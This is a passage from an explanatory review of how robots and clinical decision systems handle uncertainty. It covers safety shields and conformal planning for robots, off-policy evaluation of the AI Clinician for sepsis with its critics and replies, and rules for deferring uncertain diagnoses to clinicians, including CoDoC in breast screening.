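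Li and colleagues simulated 20 pedestrians in a 12-metre square and changed the pedestrians' speed or how the crowd flowed. Compared with adaptive circles, the ellipses reduced the uncertain area by 60% and raised coverage by 2.6 to 6.1 percentage points. In the changed settings, the full system's collision rates were 5.4 to 6.6 points lower than those of leading alternatives. Part of this gain may come from training, because the safety penalty was also set according to the average cost of the worst 5% of recent episodes. The ellipses affect that penalty but do not strictly limit the robot's movements.

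### A safety shield from August 2026

*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026) combines calibrated risk estimates with a separate set of fixed safety checks, called a shield. A vision-language-action model, a conventional planner and a library of skills supply up to 16 possible movements. A learned world model then estimates each one's progress and collision probability. The system corrects the probabilities with temperature scaling, penalises movements on which an ensemble disagrees and uses conformal prediction to set a threshold for collision risk.

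The shield contains no learned parts. It checks each movement against a map of obstacles and the robot's physical limits, and requires that the robot could still brake safely afterwards. The robot carries out the highest-ranked movement that passes every check. If none passes, it stops, backs up, looks for a new plan or asks for human help. Zhong and colleagues argue that a large penalty for collisions could not replace the shield, because a model that badly underestimates a risk could still rank a dangerous movement first.

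The researchers, who work for a robotics company, tested the system on ten simulated manipulation tasks, with 600 attempts per configuration.

| Configuration | Success | Collision | Stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot policy alone | 54% | 18% | 12% |
| With shield | 55% | 4% | 17% |
| With learned ranking | 59% | 9% | 10% |
| With both | 62% | 3% | 9% |

Most of the safety gain came from the shield, which reduced collisions from 18% to 4% of attempts without any learned uncertainty. Adding the ranking to the shield reduced collisions only from 24 to 18 in 600 attempts, which could easily be chance. Without the shield, the ranking halved the collision rate, so predicted risk can help a robot that lacks reliable checks.

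The experiment doesn't show that calibration caused this improvement. Without a calibration term in training, the risk model's expected calibration error was 0.14 instead of 0.04, but the full system's success rate fell by only 2 percentage points. The reported miss rates are also hard to interpret. Zhong and colleagues say they set each risk model's threshold to catch 90% of collisions, yet they report that their model missed 14% and random guessing missed 88%. They chose the thresholds on one set of examples and measured misses on another, which might explain the 14% but not the 88%.

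The paper reports no tests on a physical robot and leaves a comparison across robot types for later work. On the kind of computer that robots carry, a full decision typically took 590 milliseconds, too slow for most control loops, but the shield took only 14. The robot can therefore run the shield at every step and use the latest ranking when it is ready. The shield depends on its map, so it gives no protection against a glass door that the sensors miss or a person who steps into the robot's path after the check.

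### The cost of caution

Large margins can leave a robot with no permitted path. Suppose two pedestrians, each with a radius of 0.25 m, walk side by side towards a robot with a radius of 0.35 m. If their centres are 2.4 m apart, the robot would have 0.6 m of clearance on each side when passing midway between them. A margin of 0.39 m would allow it to pass, but the 0.62 m margin for the 50-step task would not. Lindemann and colleagues call this the robot freezing problem and say it is a particular risk when a planner plans far ahead.

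Guo, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *CoCoNav*, compared planners in a simulated crowd. With eight pedestrians walking towards the robot, a planner that used adaptive conformal regions averaged 102 seconds and never reached its goal within the time limit. Their own planner averaged 39 seconds and succeeded in 90% of trials, with no collisions. Each figure comes from only ten trials.

Frequent replanning is one way to reduce safety margins, because forecasts for the near future need smaller ones. In the first simulation by Lindemann and colleagues, replanning at every step reduced the average cost of the robot's path from 414 to 367 compared with a plan fixed at the start. *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (2025) builds conformal confidence levels into a search for the fastest path. Because the search includes time, it can compare waiting for a gap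 with taking a detour.

A robot could also account for people making room for it. According to Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues, planners that model this interaction perform better in practice but have offered no safety guarantees, while planners with guarantees usually assume the worst case and tend to be too cautious.

Guo and colleagues address freezing by separating planning from checking. Their planner avoids the conformal regions where possible, so it can always produce a path. A second step checks whether the path keeps the required distance from every region. If it doesn't, the robot tries a few prepared alternatives, such as slowing down or turning while braking. If none passes the check, the robot brakes and records that it had no certified action.

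With eight pedestrians, a planner that treated the regions almost as hard limits took 47 seconds on average, and its closest approach to a person averaged 0.65 m. When the planner treated them only as areas to avoid, the averages fell to 27 seconds and 0.52 m. With the added check, they were 29 seconds and 0.56 m. The robot with the check was therefore 18 seconds faster than under the near-hard limits and came 9 cm closer to people, but the 4 cm gained by adding the check was no larger than the typical variation between runs.

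In another test with eight pedestrians, this time moving in random directions, the cautious planner collided in 10% of trials and reached its goal in 20%. The planner with Guo and colleagues' calibration method always reached its goal but collided in 20% of trials. If each planner had ten trials, the cautious planner collided once and the other twice, which is too few collisions to tell which is safer.

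The formal guarantee is also weak over short periods. Under it, the share of time steps on which the robot is too close to someone is at most δ plus three other terms: the share on which it misses a pedestrian, the share on which it has no certified action, and a term that depends on the number of steps, T. This last term shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/ln T. With its scaling constant set to 1, it would still add 23 percentage points after 1,000 steps. A smaller constant tightens the bound but makes the method switch sooner to regions of unlimited size, which no path can avoid.

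Giving the robot better alternatives can offset some of the drawbacks of a strict limit. In the shield experiment, the shield alone raised the share of attempts in which the robot got stuck from 12% to 17%. Adding the ranking lowered it to 9%, because the robot could choose a movement that was both allowed and likely to make progress. Caution can also reduce performance in familiar settings. Zhang and colleagues' catastrophe penalty slightly lowered rewards in versions of the pole-balancing and driving tasks like those the agent had practised.

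Recent studies have tested some of these methods on physical robots. Li and colleagues ran their trained policy on a robot without further training, using only the robot's ordinary processor. Guo and colleagues put their system on a four-legged robot with a camera and a laser scanner, and the planner ran 50 times a second. These deployments show that conformal planning is fast enough for real use. However, Guo and colleagues give no collision rate or travel time for the physical robot, and a convincing safety test would need far more runs than their simulations had. Ten trials without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 collision-free runs in a row.

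## Choosing treatments from hospital records

Doctors cannot test an unproven dosing policy on patients repeatedly to learn how often it fails, the way engineers can test a robot, so researchers use records of past treatment. Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on these records without trying new actions. Off-policy evaluation estimates how well that policy would do, using records made while doctors followed their own judgement. The best-known result is the AI Clinician, a system for treating sepsis and the subject of Saria's article.

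### The AI Clinician

Doctors treat the low blood pressure of sepsis with intravenous fluid and with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. Too much of either can do harm, and the right balance is uncertain. A team led from Imperial College London looked for better doses in American hospital records. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* describes the procedure:

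1. Take 17,083 admissions for sepsis to the intensive-care units of one Boston hospital. Divide up to 72 hours of each record into 4-hour steps, with 48 variables per step.
2. Sort the steps into 750 clusters of similar cases and treat each cluster as a state.
3. Divide the doses of each drug into five levels, including zero, which gives 25 possible actions.
4. Set the reward at +100 for a patient who survives and −100 for one who dies, with a discount factor of 0.99.
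5. Estimate the transition model by counting how often patients moved from one state to another after each action, leaving out transitions seen fewer than five times.
6. Compute the policy with the highest expected reward under that model.

Apart from the cut-off in step 5, these steps don't account for epistemic uncertainty. The model treats a probability based on ten patients the same as one based on a thousand. The researchers did account for uncertainty when they chose a final policy. They built 500 candidate models from different samples and clusterings, and tested each model's policy on the 20% of Boston patients left out of its training. They resampled those patients many times (bootstrapping) to get a range of estimates for each policy's value, then chose the policy with the highest 95% lower bound.

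This rule avoids policies whose estimates are high but uncertain. However, a 95% lower bound is no longer 95% reliable when researchers use it to pick the best of 500 policies, because the highest estimate tends to be too high, as it was with the robot's 1,000 candidate plans. If all 500 policies were equally good and the errors in their estimates were independent, even the chosen policy's lower bound would typically be well above its true value. The bias was probably smaller here, because the policies shared patients and their errors were therefore correlated. Testing the chosen policy on new patients removes this bias.

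The researchers estimated the policy's value using 79,073 admissions to 128 other intensive-care units. On a scale from −100 to 100, the median estimate was 84.5 for the policy and 56.9 for the doctors' own treatment. The policy recommended less fluid than the doctors gave and more vasopressor. Patients received vasopressors 17% of the time, and would have received them 30% of the time under the policy.

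These values look less believable when converted to death rates. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) shows how to make the conversion. For a patient who survives with a full 18-step history, discounting reduces the reward from 100 to 100 × 0.99¹⁷, or 84.3. The doctors' 56.9 then corresponds to a mortality of 16%, close to the 16.4% of patients who died in hospital. The policy's 84.5 corresponds to no deaths. With 14 steps, about the average in the Boston data, 84.5 would correspond to a mortality of 2%. Better doses of two drugs are very unlikely to save nearly everyone with sepsis. The lower quartile of the policy's estimates was exactly 84.3, the value of a single survivor with a full history, so a few survivors may have dominated many of the resamples.

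The paper also presents a plot to confirm "good model calibration". The researchers sorted the doctors' treatments by estimated return and found that mortality was lower where the return was higher. This shows that the estimates rank patients by risk, which is discrimination, but it doesn't compare a stated probability of death with an observed one. The plot used training data and covered only treatments that doctors had chosen. It could look the same if the drugs made no difference, because the sickest patients would have low estimated returns whatever they received.

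### Importance weighting

The main figures came from importance weighting, the standard method of off-policy evaluation. Suppose doctors gave a drug to 20 of 100 similar patients, chosen at random, and a new policy would give it to all 100. Importance weighting estimates the new policy's results from the outcomes of the 20 treated patients, counting each of them as five.

The same idea extends to a series of decisions. Under a policy π, the probability of a patient's whole history is

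P(s₀) · π(a₀ | s₀) · T(s₁ | s₀, a₀) · π(a₁ | s₁) · T(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · …

To find how much more likely the history would be under the new policy, divide this expression for the new policy by the same expression for the doctors' policy. The starting state and the transitions cancel, because a patient's body responds to a dose in the same way whoever chose it. The remaining factor is the patient's weight,

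w = ∏ₜ π_new(aₜ | sₜ) / π_doctors(aₜ | sₜ).

The average of each patient's weight times their total reward is an unbiased estimate of the new policy's value. The AI Clinician's evaluation used a weighted version, which usually divides by the sum of the weights. This introduces some bias but makes the estimate much less erratic.

The method's main attraction is that it needs no transition model. But it needs the probability that doctors would choose each treatment, and the recorded state must include everything that influenced both the doctor's choice and the outcome. Suppose doctors give more vasopressor to patients whose skin looks mottled, and the database doesn't record mottling. The drug will then look harmful because those patients were already sicker. Statisticians call this confounding, and no calculation on the records alone can rule it out.

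Long histories also leave few usable patients if the new policy always recommends a single action, because one disagreement with the doctor reduces a patient's weight to zero. If doctors matched the policy at 80% of steps, independently, the chance of matching at all 18 would be 0.8¹⁸, or 1.8%, and only about 62 of the 3,417 Boston test patients would count. The real agreement was lower. Patients in the larger database received close to the recommended vasopressor dose 58% of the time and close to the recommended fluid dose 36% of the time. If matches at 36% of steps were independent, probably none of the 79,073 histories would match throughout. Agreement at one step probably makes agreement at the next more likely, so the true number would be higher.

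To give every patient some weight, the developers softened the policy for the evaluation, so that it took the recommended action 99% of the time and spread the other 1% over the remaining 24 actions. This helps only to a limited extent, because each mismatch still sharply reduces a patient's weight. In the 80% example, if doctors spread their other choices evenly, each match multiplies the weight by 0.99/0.8, or 1.24, and each mismatch multiplies it by 0.05. A patient with one mismatch therefore counts only 1/25 as much as a patient with none.

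Researchers measure the result with the effective sample size,

(Σ w)² / Σ w².

This equals the number of patients if all the weights are the same, and 1 if a single patient has all the weight. In the 80% example, softening raises it from about 62 to about 88, which is still less than 3% of the 3,417 patients.

Gottesman and colleagues measured this problem in real data. They trained a similar policy on the Boston records, also with 750 clusters, and tested it on 3,855 patients. On average, only 25 of those patients had nonzero weight, and their stays were unusually short, averaging 3.7 steps compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common action in each state matched the full histories of only 167 patients.

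Never giving either drug appeared to be the best policy under one weighted estimator. The only patients whose treatment matched this policy were those who received neither drug, and they were less ill than the rest. Another estimator, which used a learned model to reduce noise, ranked the trained policy above the doctors. But the learned model was too optimistic, and the advantage disappeared with the model-free estimator.

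### The doctors' probabilities

Hospital databases don't record the probability that a doctor would choose each dose, so researchers have to estimate it, and small errors multiply with each step. If doctors choose the recommended action with a probability of 0.4 at each step but the estimate is 0.5, then after 18 steps in which the doctor's choice matches the recommendation, the patient's weight is too small by a factor of (0.5/0.4)¹⁸, or about 55.

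The weighted version cancels the error if every weight is wrong by the same factor, but not if the model's estimates are worse for some patients than for others. Suppose half the matching patients are moderately ill, with a mortality of 10%, and half are severely ill, with a mortality of 40%. If the model overestimates the probabilities only for the severely ill, making their weights 55 times too small, the estimated mortality is 10.5% instead of 25%.

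Raghu, Gottesman and colleagues (2018), in *Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, found that models fail in roughly this way. In a simulated navigation task, an average error of 0.06 in the action probabilities could change the estimated value by more than 50%. They also compared four models of doctors' choices in sepsis. The table gives the total variation distance between each model's probabilities and a reference, where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. Severity is a score for organ failure.

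| Severity | Logistic regression | Random forest | Neural network | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| 5–9 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 10–13 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| 14–23 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.20 |

The neural network was worst for the sickest patients, for whom there were fewer records, and it was often overconfident. The nearest-neighbour method, which looks up what doctors did for the most similar patients, had the smallest distance from the reference in every group. The comparison favours this method somewhat, because the reference was also computed from nearest neighbours, in a separate set of patients.

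A second test avoids that problem. Raghu and colleagues split the patients into two groups and used one group's records to estimate the average result in the other, which they already knew. With importance weighting, nearest neighbours gave a mean squared error of 2.48 for a random split, compared with 4.04 for the neural network. When the split depended on who had received vasopressors, the errors were 2.04 and 4.65. With an estimator that also relied on a learned reward model, the choice between the two methods made almost no difference, because the reward model's errors dominated.

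Here calibration has a measurable benefit in medicine, but it makes the evaluation more accurate, not the treatment better. The AI Clinician's evaluation was also sensitive to how the doctors' behaviour was estimated. When its developers kept the chosen policy fixed and estimated that behaviour from 500 different clusterings, the policy's lower bound exceeded the doctors' upper bound only 66.4% of the time.

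*Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy* (Hanna, Niekum and Stone, 2018) found that estimating the doctors' treatment probabilities from the same records used for the evaluation often gives a smaller error than using the true probabilities. If doctors give a drug half the time but 60 of these 100 patients happened to get it, using 0.6 instead of 0.5 corrects for that chance difference.

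Researchers can also calibrate the weights. *Bellman Calibration for Marginalized Importance Weighting in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that calibration reduced the average error in estimated policy value from 2.99 to 0.71 on D4RL, a collection of simulated tasks, and from 0.18 to 0.11 on a pole-balancing task. None of these tasks is medical, and calibrated weights still can't correct for unrecorded patient characteristics.

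### The critics and the reply

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, noticed that in the AI Clinician's results, never giving drugs scored higher than the doctors' treatment in most of the 500 models. They thought this pointed to a fault in the model or in the evaluation. They trained their own version on 5,366 patients who had received both drugs, and described one patient for whom it recommended no treatment through hours of dangerously low blood pressure.

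They also objected to the 4-hour steps. A patient's blood pressure can collapse and then recover after a vasopressor within a single step. The record may then show normal pressure together with the drug, so the system could learn to give vasopressors to patients who don't need them.

The developers, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, replied a month later in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). Like Gottesman and colleagues, they attribute the no-drug result to an estimate that uses only the healthiest patients. They argue that the AI Clinician's score doesn't have this flaw, because its policy gives more vasopressor than doctors do, and a policy biased towards healthy patients would give less.

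That answer is only partly convincing. It shows that the AI Clinician isn't the extreme case, but the patients who match it could still be unusually likely to survive. A direct check would examine which patients have most of the weight and how ill they were, but the reply relies on the recommended doses instead.

Komorowski and colleagues have a stronger case against the replication, which used different patients, hourly steps and a different model. One patient's chart is also weak evidence. Jeter and colleagues also wrongly described importance weighting as part of the system's training. The transition model produced the policies, and the weights were used only to score them and choose which of the 500 to keep.

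Jeter and colleagues also asked for evidence that the transition model fits the data. In reply, the developers simulated 2.5 million patients under the doctors' policy, and the predicted mortality was 22.47%, compared with 22.5% in the records. But the model in the example of the robot with the glass passed the same kind of test and still led the robot to choose the wrong action.

The reply concedes that 4 hours is "quite coarse" and calls the system "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device. It also points out a weakness in the evidence that mortality was lowest when doctors' doses matched the recommendations. The plots averaged the difference between given and recommended doses over each patient's stay, so a patient who got a litre too much fluid and later a litre too little counted as a perfect match.

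More fundamentally, those plots don't reliably distinguish a good policy from a bad one. Gottesman and colleagues drew the same kind of plot for their own policy, for random doses and for no treatment, and all three showed the lowest mortality where the doctors' doses were closest to the recommended ones. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, and most of the recommended doses were close to zero on the scale of the plot, so a large gap between the two doses mostly identifies a very sick patient. *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) still used such a comparison to assess its policy four years later.

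Some of the AI Clinician's developers helped write *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019), which addresses these problems. They advise readers to ask whether the system had all the information that doctors used, how many patients actually contributed to the evaluation, and whether the policy would behave as intended in use. They conclude that records are more reliable for refining existing practice than for discovering new treatments.

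### Pessimism about rare treatments

The guidelines' conclusion has a technical counterpart called pessimism, which means judging each action by a lower bound on its estimated value. An offline agent tends to choose rare actions whose value it overestimates, much as a planner favours plans whose value its model overestimates. Suppose 320 of 400 patients in some state survived after treatment A, and all 5 who received treatment B survived. A naive agent would choose B because its estimated survival rate is 100%, compared with 80% for A, but a pessimistic agent would choose A because the 95% lower bounds are about 76% for A and 55% for B.

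A general form of the rule is to choose the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) − β · u(s, a),

where Q is the estimated future reward, u is its uncertainty and β sets the strength of the penalty. LinUCB, the bandit algorithm in the planning experiments, adds the uncertainty instead of subtracting it. It can afford to, because it can try an action and learn from the result. An offline agent never gets the result, so its mistake would remain until a patient received the treatment.

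Other versions don't need an explicit uncertainty estimate. Conservative Q-learning (Kumar et al., 2020) lowers the estimated values of actions that are uncommon in the data. Batch-constrained Q-learning chooses only among actions that doctors would choose with at least a minimum probability. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) uses this method.

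The AI Clinician's cut-off of five was a simple form of the same idea, and Komorowski and colleagues cite it as a safety feature. They report that more than 5% of patients had received the recommended action in 513 of the 750 states, which leaves 237 states, almost a third, where 5% or fewer had. A cut-off also does not favour the better-supported actions among those that pass, so Treatment B, with its five survivors, would pass and be chosen.

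Some policies learned without enough caution are dangerous. In experiments published in 2018, Gottesman and colleagues found that learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients receive aggressive treatment and many die anyway, so the records associate aggressive treatment with death and contain almost no examples of minimal treatment. A pessimistic agent would reject minimal treatment because so few similar patients had received it.

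Pessimism keeps a policy close to current practice even where current practice is wrong. It also protects only against errors caused by having too few records. If ten thousand records all have the same confounding, the estimate will be precise but wrong, and the penalty will be close to zero.

### Ranges of treatment

A system can show uncertainty to the doctor instead of penalising it. Liu and colleagues trained a policy on 21,189 intensive-care stays from the Boston database, with 200 states and 30 dose combinations. They repeated the training on 100 random resamples of the patients, which gave 100 estimates of the value of every action in every state. In each state, the system accepts actions whose values are not significantly below the best one, rejects actions whose values are significantly below it, and marks actions that doctors never tried there as unobserved.

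In one state, for example, the highest-valued action was to give no vasopressor and between 500 and 960 millilitres of fluid over 4 hours. The doctor would see this alongside the other accepted doses. If the best action's value is very uncertain, more alternatives should pass, which leaves more to the doctor's judgement. The unobserved label is also useful because the doctor can learn from it that the records contain no evidence about a dose, which a low score would not show.

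The system rejected 69.9% of the doctors' decisions, supposedly with 99% confidence. Doctors may well have been giving poor doses, but the statistical test probably explains part of this figure. Liu and colleagues compared the 100 estimates for one action with the 100 for another as if each estimate were a separate piece of evidence. But all the estimates come from the same patients, and a computer can produce more of them without any new patient data.

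Suppose the recommended action has an estimated value of 0.60 and another has 0.52, each with a standard deviation of 0.10 across the resamples. If the errors are independent, the second action has roughly a 29% chance of being better. Yet the test would reject it with far more than 99% confidence. With enough resamples, it would reject any action whose average was even slightly lower. Accepting every action with, say, at least a 5% chance of being the best would give larger sets that reflect the uncertainty more accurately.

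Liu and colleagues also identify a bias that resampling cannot detect. When one state includes both sicker and less sick patients, the less sick ones receive less treatment and survive more often, so the system learns to recommend less treatment for everyone in that state. They reduced the problem by forming states from the measurements most closely related to treatment and outcome, which better separated patients in septic shock from the others. They think resampling captures variation among similar patients but not biases or coincidences in the whole dataset.

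Other researchers train agents to learn sets of acceptable treatments directly. In 2020, Tang and colleagues proposed a method for finding treatments with nearly equal expected rewards. Such a method has to account for losses that add up over repeated choices. If an acceptable treatment may be up to 1 point worse than the best and the doctor picks the worst acceptable one at each of 18 steps, the total loss could reach 18 points.

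Recommending sets of treatments also makes evaluation easier, because more patient histories match the recommendations. If doctors choose a treatment within the recommended set at 95% of steps, about 1,360 of the 3,417 Boston test histories match at every step, compared with 62 at 80% agreement. But a wide set may match most doctors because it rules out very little, so its value will be close to the value of the doctors' choices.

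### States with no way back

Hospital records can help identify treatments to avoid even when they can't show which treatment is best. In 2021, Fatemi and colleagues proposed searching sepsis records for medical dead ends, meaning states from which a patient will die whatever the treatment. Their rule limits how often a policy may choose a treatment, based on the treatment's chance of leading to a dead end. If that chance is 70%, the policy should choose the treatment at most 30% of the time.

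A dead end is hard to tell from a run of bad outcomes. If eight patients reached a state and all of them died, the true chance of survival could still be as high as 31%, at 95% confidence. Some may have died because doctors had stopped active treatment. An overconfident system could then label a patient as lost when a different treatment would have saved them. It is therefore safer to use a dead-end warning as a reason to treat patients before they reach such a state than as a reason to give up on them.

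### A safety case for the AI Clinician

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Engineers have long written safety cases for machinery. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), who included several of the AI Clinician's developers, applied this approach to the system in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*. They defined four hazardous decisions with clinicians' help and counted how often doctors and the system made them, rather than estimating survival.

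| Patient's condition | Hazardous decision | How often doctors made it |
|---|---|---|
| Low blood pressure | No vasopressor and little or no fluid | 54% of 29,089 cases |
| High blood pressure | Maximum vasopressor | 2.5% of 118,869 cases |
| Low blood pressure and probably short of fluid | No fluid | 54% of 661 cases |
| Adequate blood pressure and probably overloaded with fluid | Maximum fluid | 37% of 9,409 cases |

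The original AI Clinician made significantly fewer hazardous decisions than the doctors in three of the four situations, and the difference in the third row was not significant. Festor and colleagues then retrained the system with a penalty of 30 points for each hazardous decision, which they set by trial and error. Out of 984,269 decision points, the doctors made 21,489 hazardous decisions, the original system made 20,079, and the retrained system made 18,929, or 12% fewer than the doctors.

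Counting hazards has a big advantage over importance weighting, because anyone can check whether a recommendation meets the definition of a hazard without knowing what would have happened to the patient. But the count depends on how hazards are defined. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that doctors probably had good reasons for some of the decisions counted as hazardous. For instance, doctors sometimes raise blood pressure deliberately after certain brain haemorrhages. Some patients with untreated low blood pressure were also probably near the end of life, which inflates the doctors' total.

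The retrained system still recommended nearly 19,000 hazardous actions, because a penalty only discourages them. A fixed rule, like the robot shield of Zhong and colleagues, could block them all. But in medicine a complete block would sometimes stop the right treatment, so it may be better to ask the doctor to confirm any dose the rule flags.

Festor and colleagues also repeated the off-policy evaluation and got median values of 99.5 for the original policy, 90 for the retrained one and 0 for the doctors. If the scale was again −100 to 100, these values would mean that almost nobody dies under the original policy and that about half of patients die under the doctors. Neither is believable, so the figures are poor evidence for the claim that retraining made the policy safer with little loss of performance. The team avoided using off-policy evaluation to judge whether the hazardous decisions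 harmed patients, citing its methodological problems.

This safety case did not use uncertainty estimates. Festor and colleagues suggest combining them with the safety constraints in future work, and say that their approach is necessary but not sufficient. The study did not include field testing, which their assurance method also requires.

Formal verification would check the constraints more strictly. With 750 states and 25 actions, a program can examine every state and prove that the policy never recommends a forbidden dose. This proof would be valuable if the states were precise enough, but a state that mixes normal and low blood pressure would undermine it. The program can also calculate the exact probability of death under the transition model, though the result would be subject to the errors that the model takes from the records.

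### The evidence by 2026

In 2025, Sun and Tang revisited the long-standing criticism of 4-hour time steps. Ten of the 13 sepsis studies they list from 2017 to 2025 used only 4-hour steps. They compared steps of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours on the same Boston patients. They based each decision on data from the previous time window, so that a blood pressure already corrected by a drug could not be mistaken for the reading that prompted it.

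Shorter steps show changes in a patient sooner but make evaluation harder. An 80-hour record has 20 steps at 4 hours and 80 steps at 1 hour, so the importance weight becomes a product of 80 ratios instead of 20. Sun and Tang capped the largest weights and converted doses between step lengths to test every policy on every version of the data. The results depended on the learning method. The best and most stable policies overall used 1-hour or 2-hour steps with a fixed nearest-neighbour model of the doctors' choices. This is a good reason to stop treating 4 hours as the default, although the ranking of the policies still depends on importance weighting.

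Researchers were still using the same kind of evidence in October 2026. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), which mainly studies how critical-care physicians respond to advice, estimates the value of its recommended treatments from held-out records. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), another study of clinicians' reactions, cites a possible reduction in sepsis mortality from about 13% to 5% with models like the AI Clinician.

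No trial appears to have shown that patients with sepsis do better when doctors follow a policy of this kind. The AI Clinician's developers called for a trial in their original paper, and Liu and colleagues describe a randomised trial as the gold standard for any treatment guideline. If the retrospective estimates were right, a trial would need only about 60 patients in each group to detect a fall in mortality from 16% to 2% with 80% power. A fall from 16% to 14% would still save many lives, but detecting it would take about 5,000 patients in each group.

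## Passing uncertain cases to a clinician

An agent can decide the cases it is sure of and pass the rest to a clinician, which researchers call deferral. Deferral uses calibration more directly than most of the methods above, because the agent compares its chance of error with a fixed limit.

### The deferral rule

Suppose a hospital can put the harm of an error and the cost of a referral on one scale. If the model's chance of error on a case is e, an automatic decision costs e × (cost of an error) on average. The agent should therefore hand over the case when

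e > (cost of a referral) / (cost of an error).

If an error has a loss of 50 and a referral has a loss of 1, the agent should act alone only when it is more than 98% confident. *Second opinion needed* (Kompa, Snoek and Beam, 2021) describes a loss function with the same trade-off, which assigns 0 to a right answer, 1 to a wrong one and α to abstaining. In this example, α would be 1/50, or 0.02.

The rule works only if the confidence is calibrated. Suppose the model gives 98% confidence for a group of patients but is right about only 90% of them. The hospital expects each automated case to cost 0.02 × 50 = 1, but the average cost is 0.1 × 50 = 5. Over 1,000 such patients, the model makes about 100 errors instead of 20. Underconfidence is less harmful here. If the model gives 95% confidence and is right 99% of the time, the agent refers each patient at a cost of 1, when deciding for itself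 would have cost 0.5.

Some errors usually do more harm than others. The designers of a sepsis alarm might assign a loss of 50 to a missed case, 2 to a false alarm and 1 to a referral. For a patient whose probability of sepsis is q, the expected loss is 50q if the system stays silent and 2(1 − q) if it sounds the alarm. Silence is therefore best when q is below 2%, the alarm is best when q is above 50%, and referral is best in between. A system that referred only patients near 50% would stay silent about a patient at 10%, with an expected loss of 5 instead of the 1 for a referral.

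Clinicians also make mistakes, so if the clinician would get a case wrong with probability h, the agent should hand it over only when e − h exceeds the same ratio. If an error costs 50, a referral costs 1, and the clinician misjudges 5% of such cases, the agent should keep any case where its own chance of error is below 7%. If the clinician would be wrong 12% of the time and the agent 10%, referring the case increases both the cost and the chance of error.

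### Confidence thresholds and learned deferral

The simplest systems ignore the clinician's error rate and compare the model's confidence with a threshold. Engineers can derive the threshold from costs or from a target, such as 95% accuracy on the cases the model keeps. Kompa and colleagues note that either kind of rule can be converted into the other.

Another suggestion is to flag patients whose estimated risk varies a lot when the model is retrained on resampled data. Flagging helps if the clinician can order a test, but not if she has only the same data as the model. The same applies to Patient Y, about whom the models in the ensemble disagreed.

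Learned deferral uses data to fit the rule for when a model should hand a case to a clinician. The fullest version uses records of what clinicians decided on the same cases, so it can estimate their error rate as well as the model's. Where no such records exist, engineers assume a fixed penalty for each referral.

In *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022) tested whether uncertainty estimates improve the learned rule when the penalty is fixed. They trained 50 networks for each diagnosis. Another network then took the 50 outputs and two entropy measures, and either made a diagnosis or deferred. They compared this system with a single network that learned to diagnose or defer directly from the patient's data. The table shows how many patients each system had to defer to reach the same F1 score on the patients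 it diagnosed itself. The F1 score combines missed cases and false positives.

| Diagnosis | F1 score | Deferred, with uncertainty inputs | Deferred, without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid around the lungs (X-rays) | 0.96 | 36% | 69% |
| Heart attack (discharge summaries) | 0.88 | 38% | 55% |
| Any other serious condition (insurance claims) | 0.82 | 49% | 54% |

This comes close to isolating the effect of the uncertainty estimate, but 50 networks may also diagnose better than one, which would itself reduce deferrals. For heart attacks, a plain threshold on the ensemble's disagreement did almost as well as the learned rule. It deferred 51% of patients to reach an F1 score of at least 0.90, compared with 49% for the learned rule.

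CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow) uses clinicians' records and works with existing diagnostic software without changing it. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), most of them at Google or DeepMind, describe it in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2023.

1. Collect past cases with the software's score, the clinician's decision and the true diagnosis.
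2. At each score, estimate how often the software and the clinician were right, separately for patients with and without the disease.
3. Decide how much catching the disease matters relative to avoiding false positives, and mark the scores at which the clinician does better by that standard.
4. For each new patient, use the software's answer unless the score is in a marked range.

Suppose software gave 1,000 past mammograms scores in a certain range and called them all normal, but 10 of the women had cancer. Radiologists reading the same mammograms caught 6 of the 10 cancers and wrongly recalled 40 of the 990 healthy women. Passing cases in this range to radiologists would catch 6 more cancers but add 40 false recalls, which is worthwhile if a missed cancer is at least 6.7 times as bad as a false recall.

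The software's score doesn't have to be calibrated, because CoDoC learns from past outcomes what each score means. But CoDoC uses only the score, so it treats two women with the same score alike, even if a radiologist would find one mammogram easier to read than the other. Past cases with cancer are also scarce, and many different score ranges may fit them equally well. To address this, CoDoC smooths its estimates across neighbouring scores.

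### Breast screening

Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on the mammograms of 25,856 British women, of whom 414 had a cancer confirmed within 39 months. In Britain, two radiologists read each mammogram, and a third opinion may settle disagreements.

| | Cancers caught | Healthy women cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| First reader alone | 62.7% | 92.8% |
| Two readers with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% |
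| CoDoC, deferring to the first reader | 64.4% | 96.5% |
| CoDoC, deferring to two readers with arbitration | 68.3% | 96.9% |

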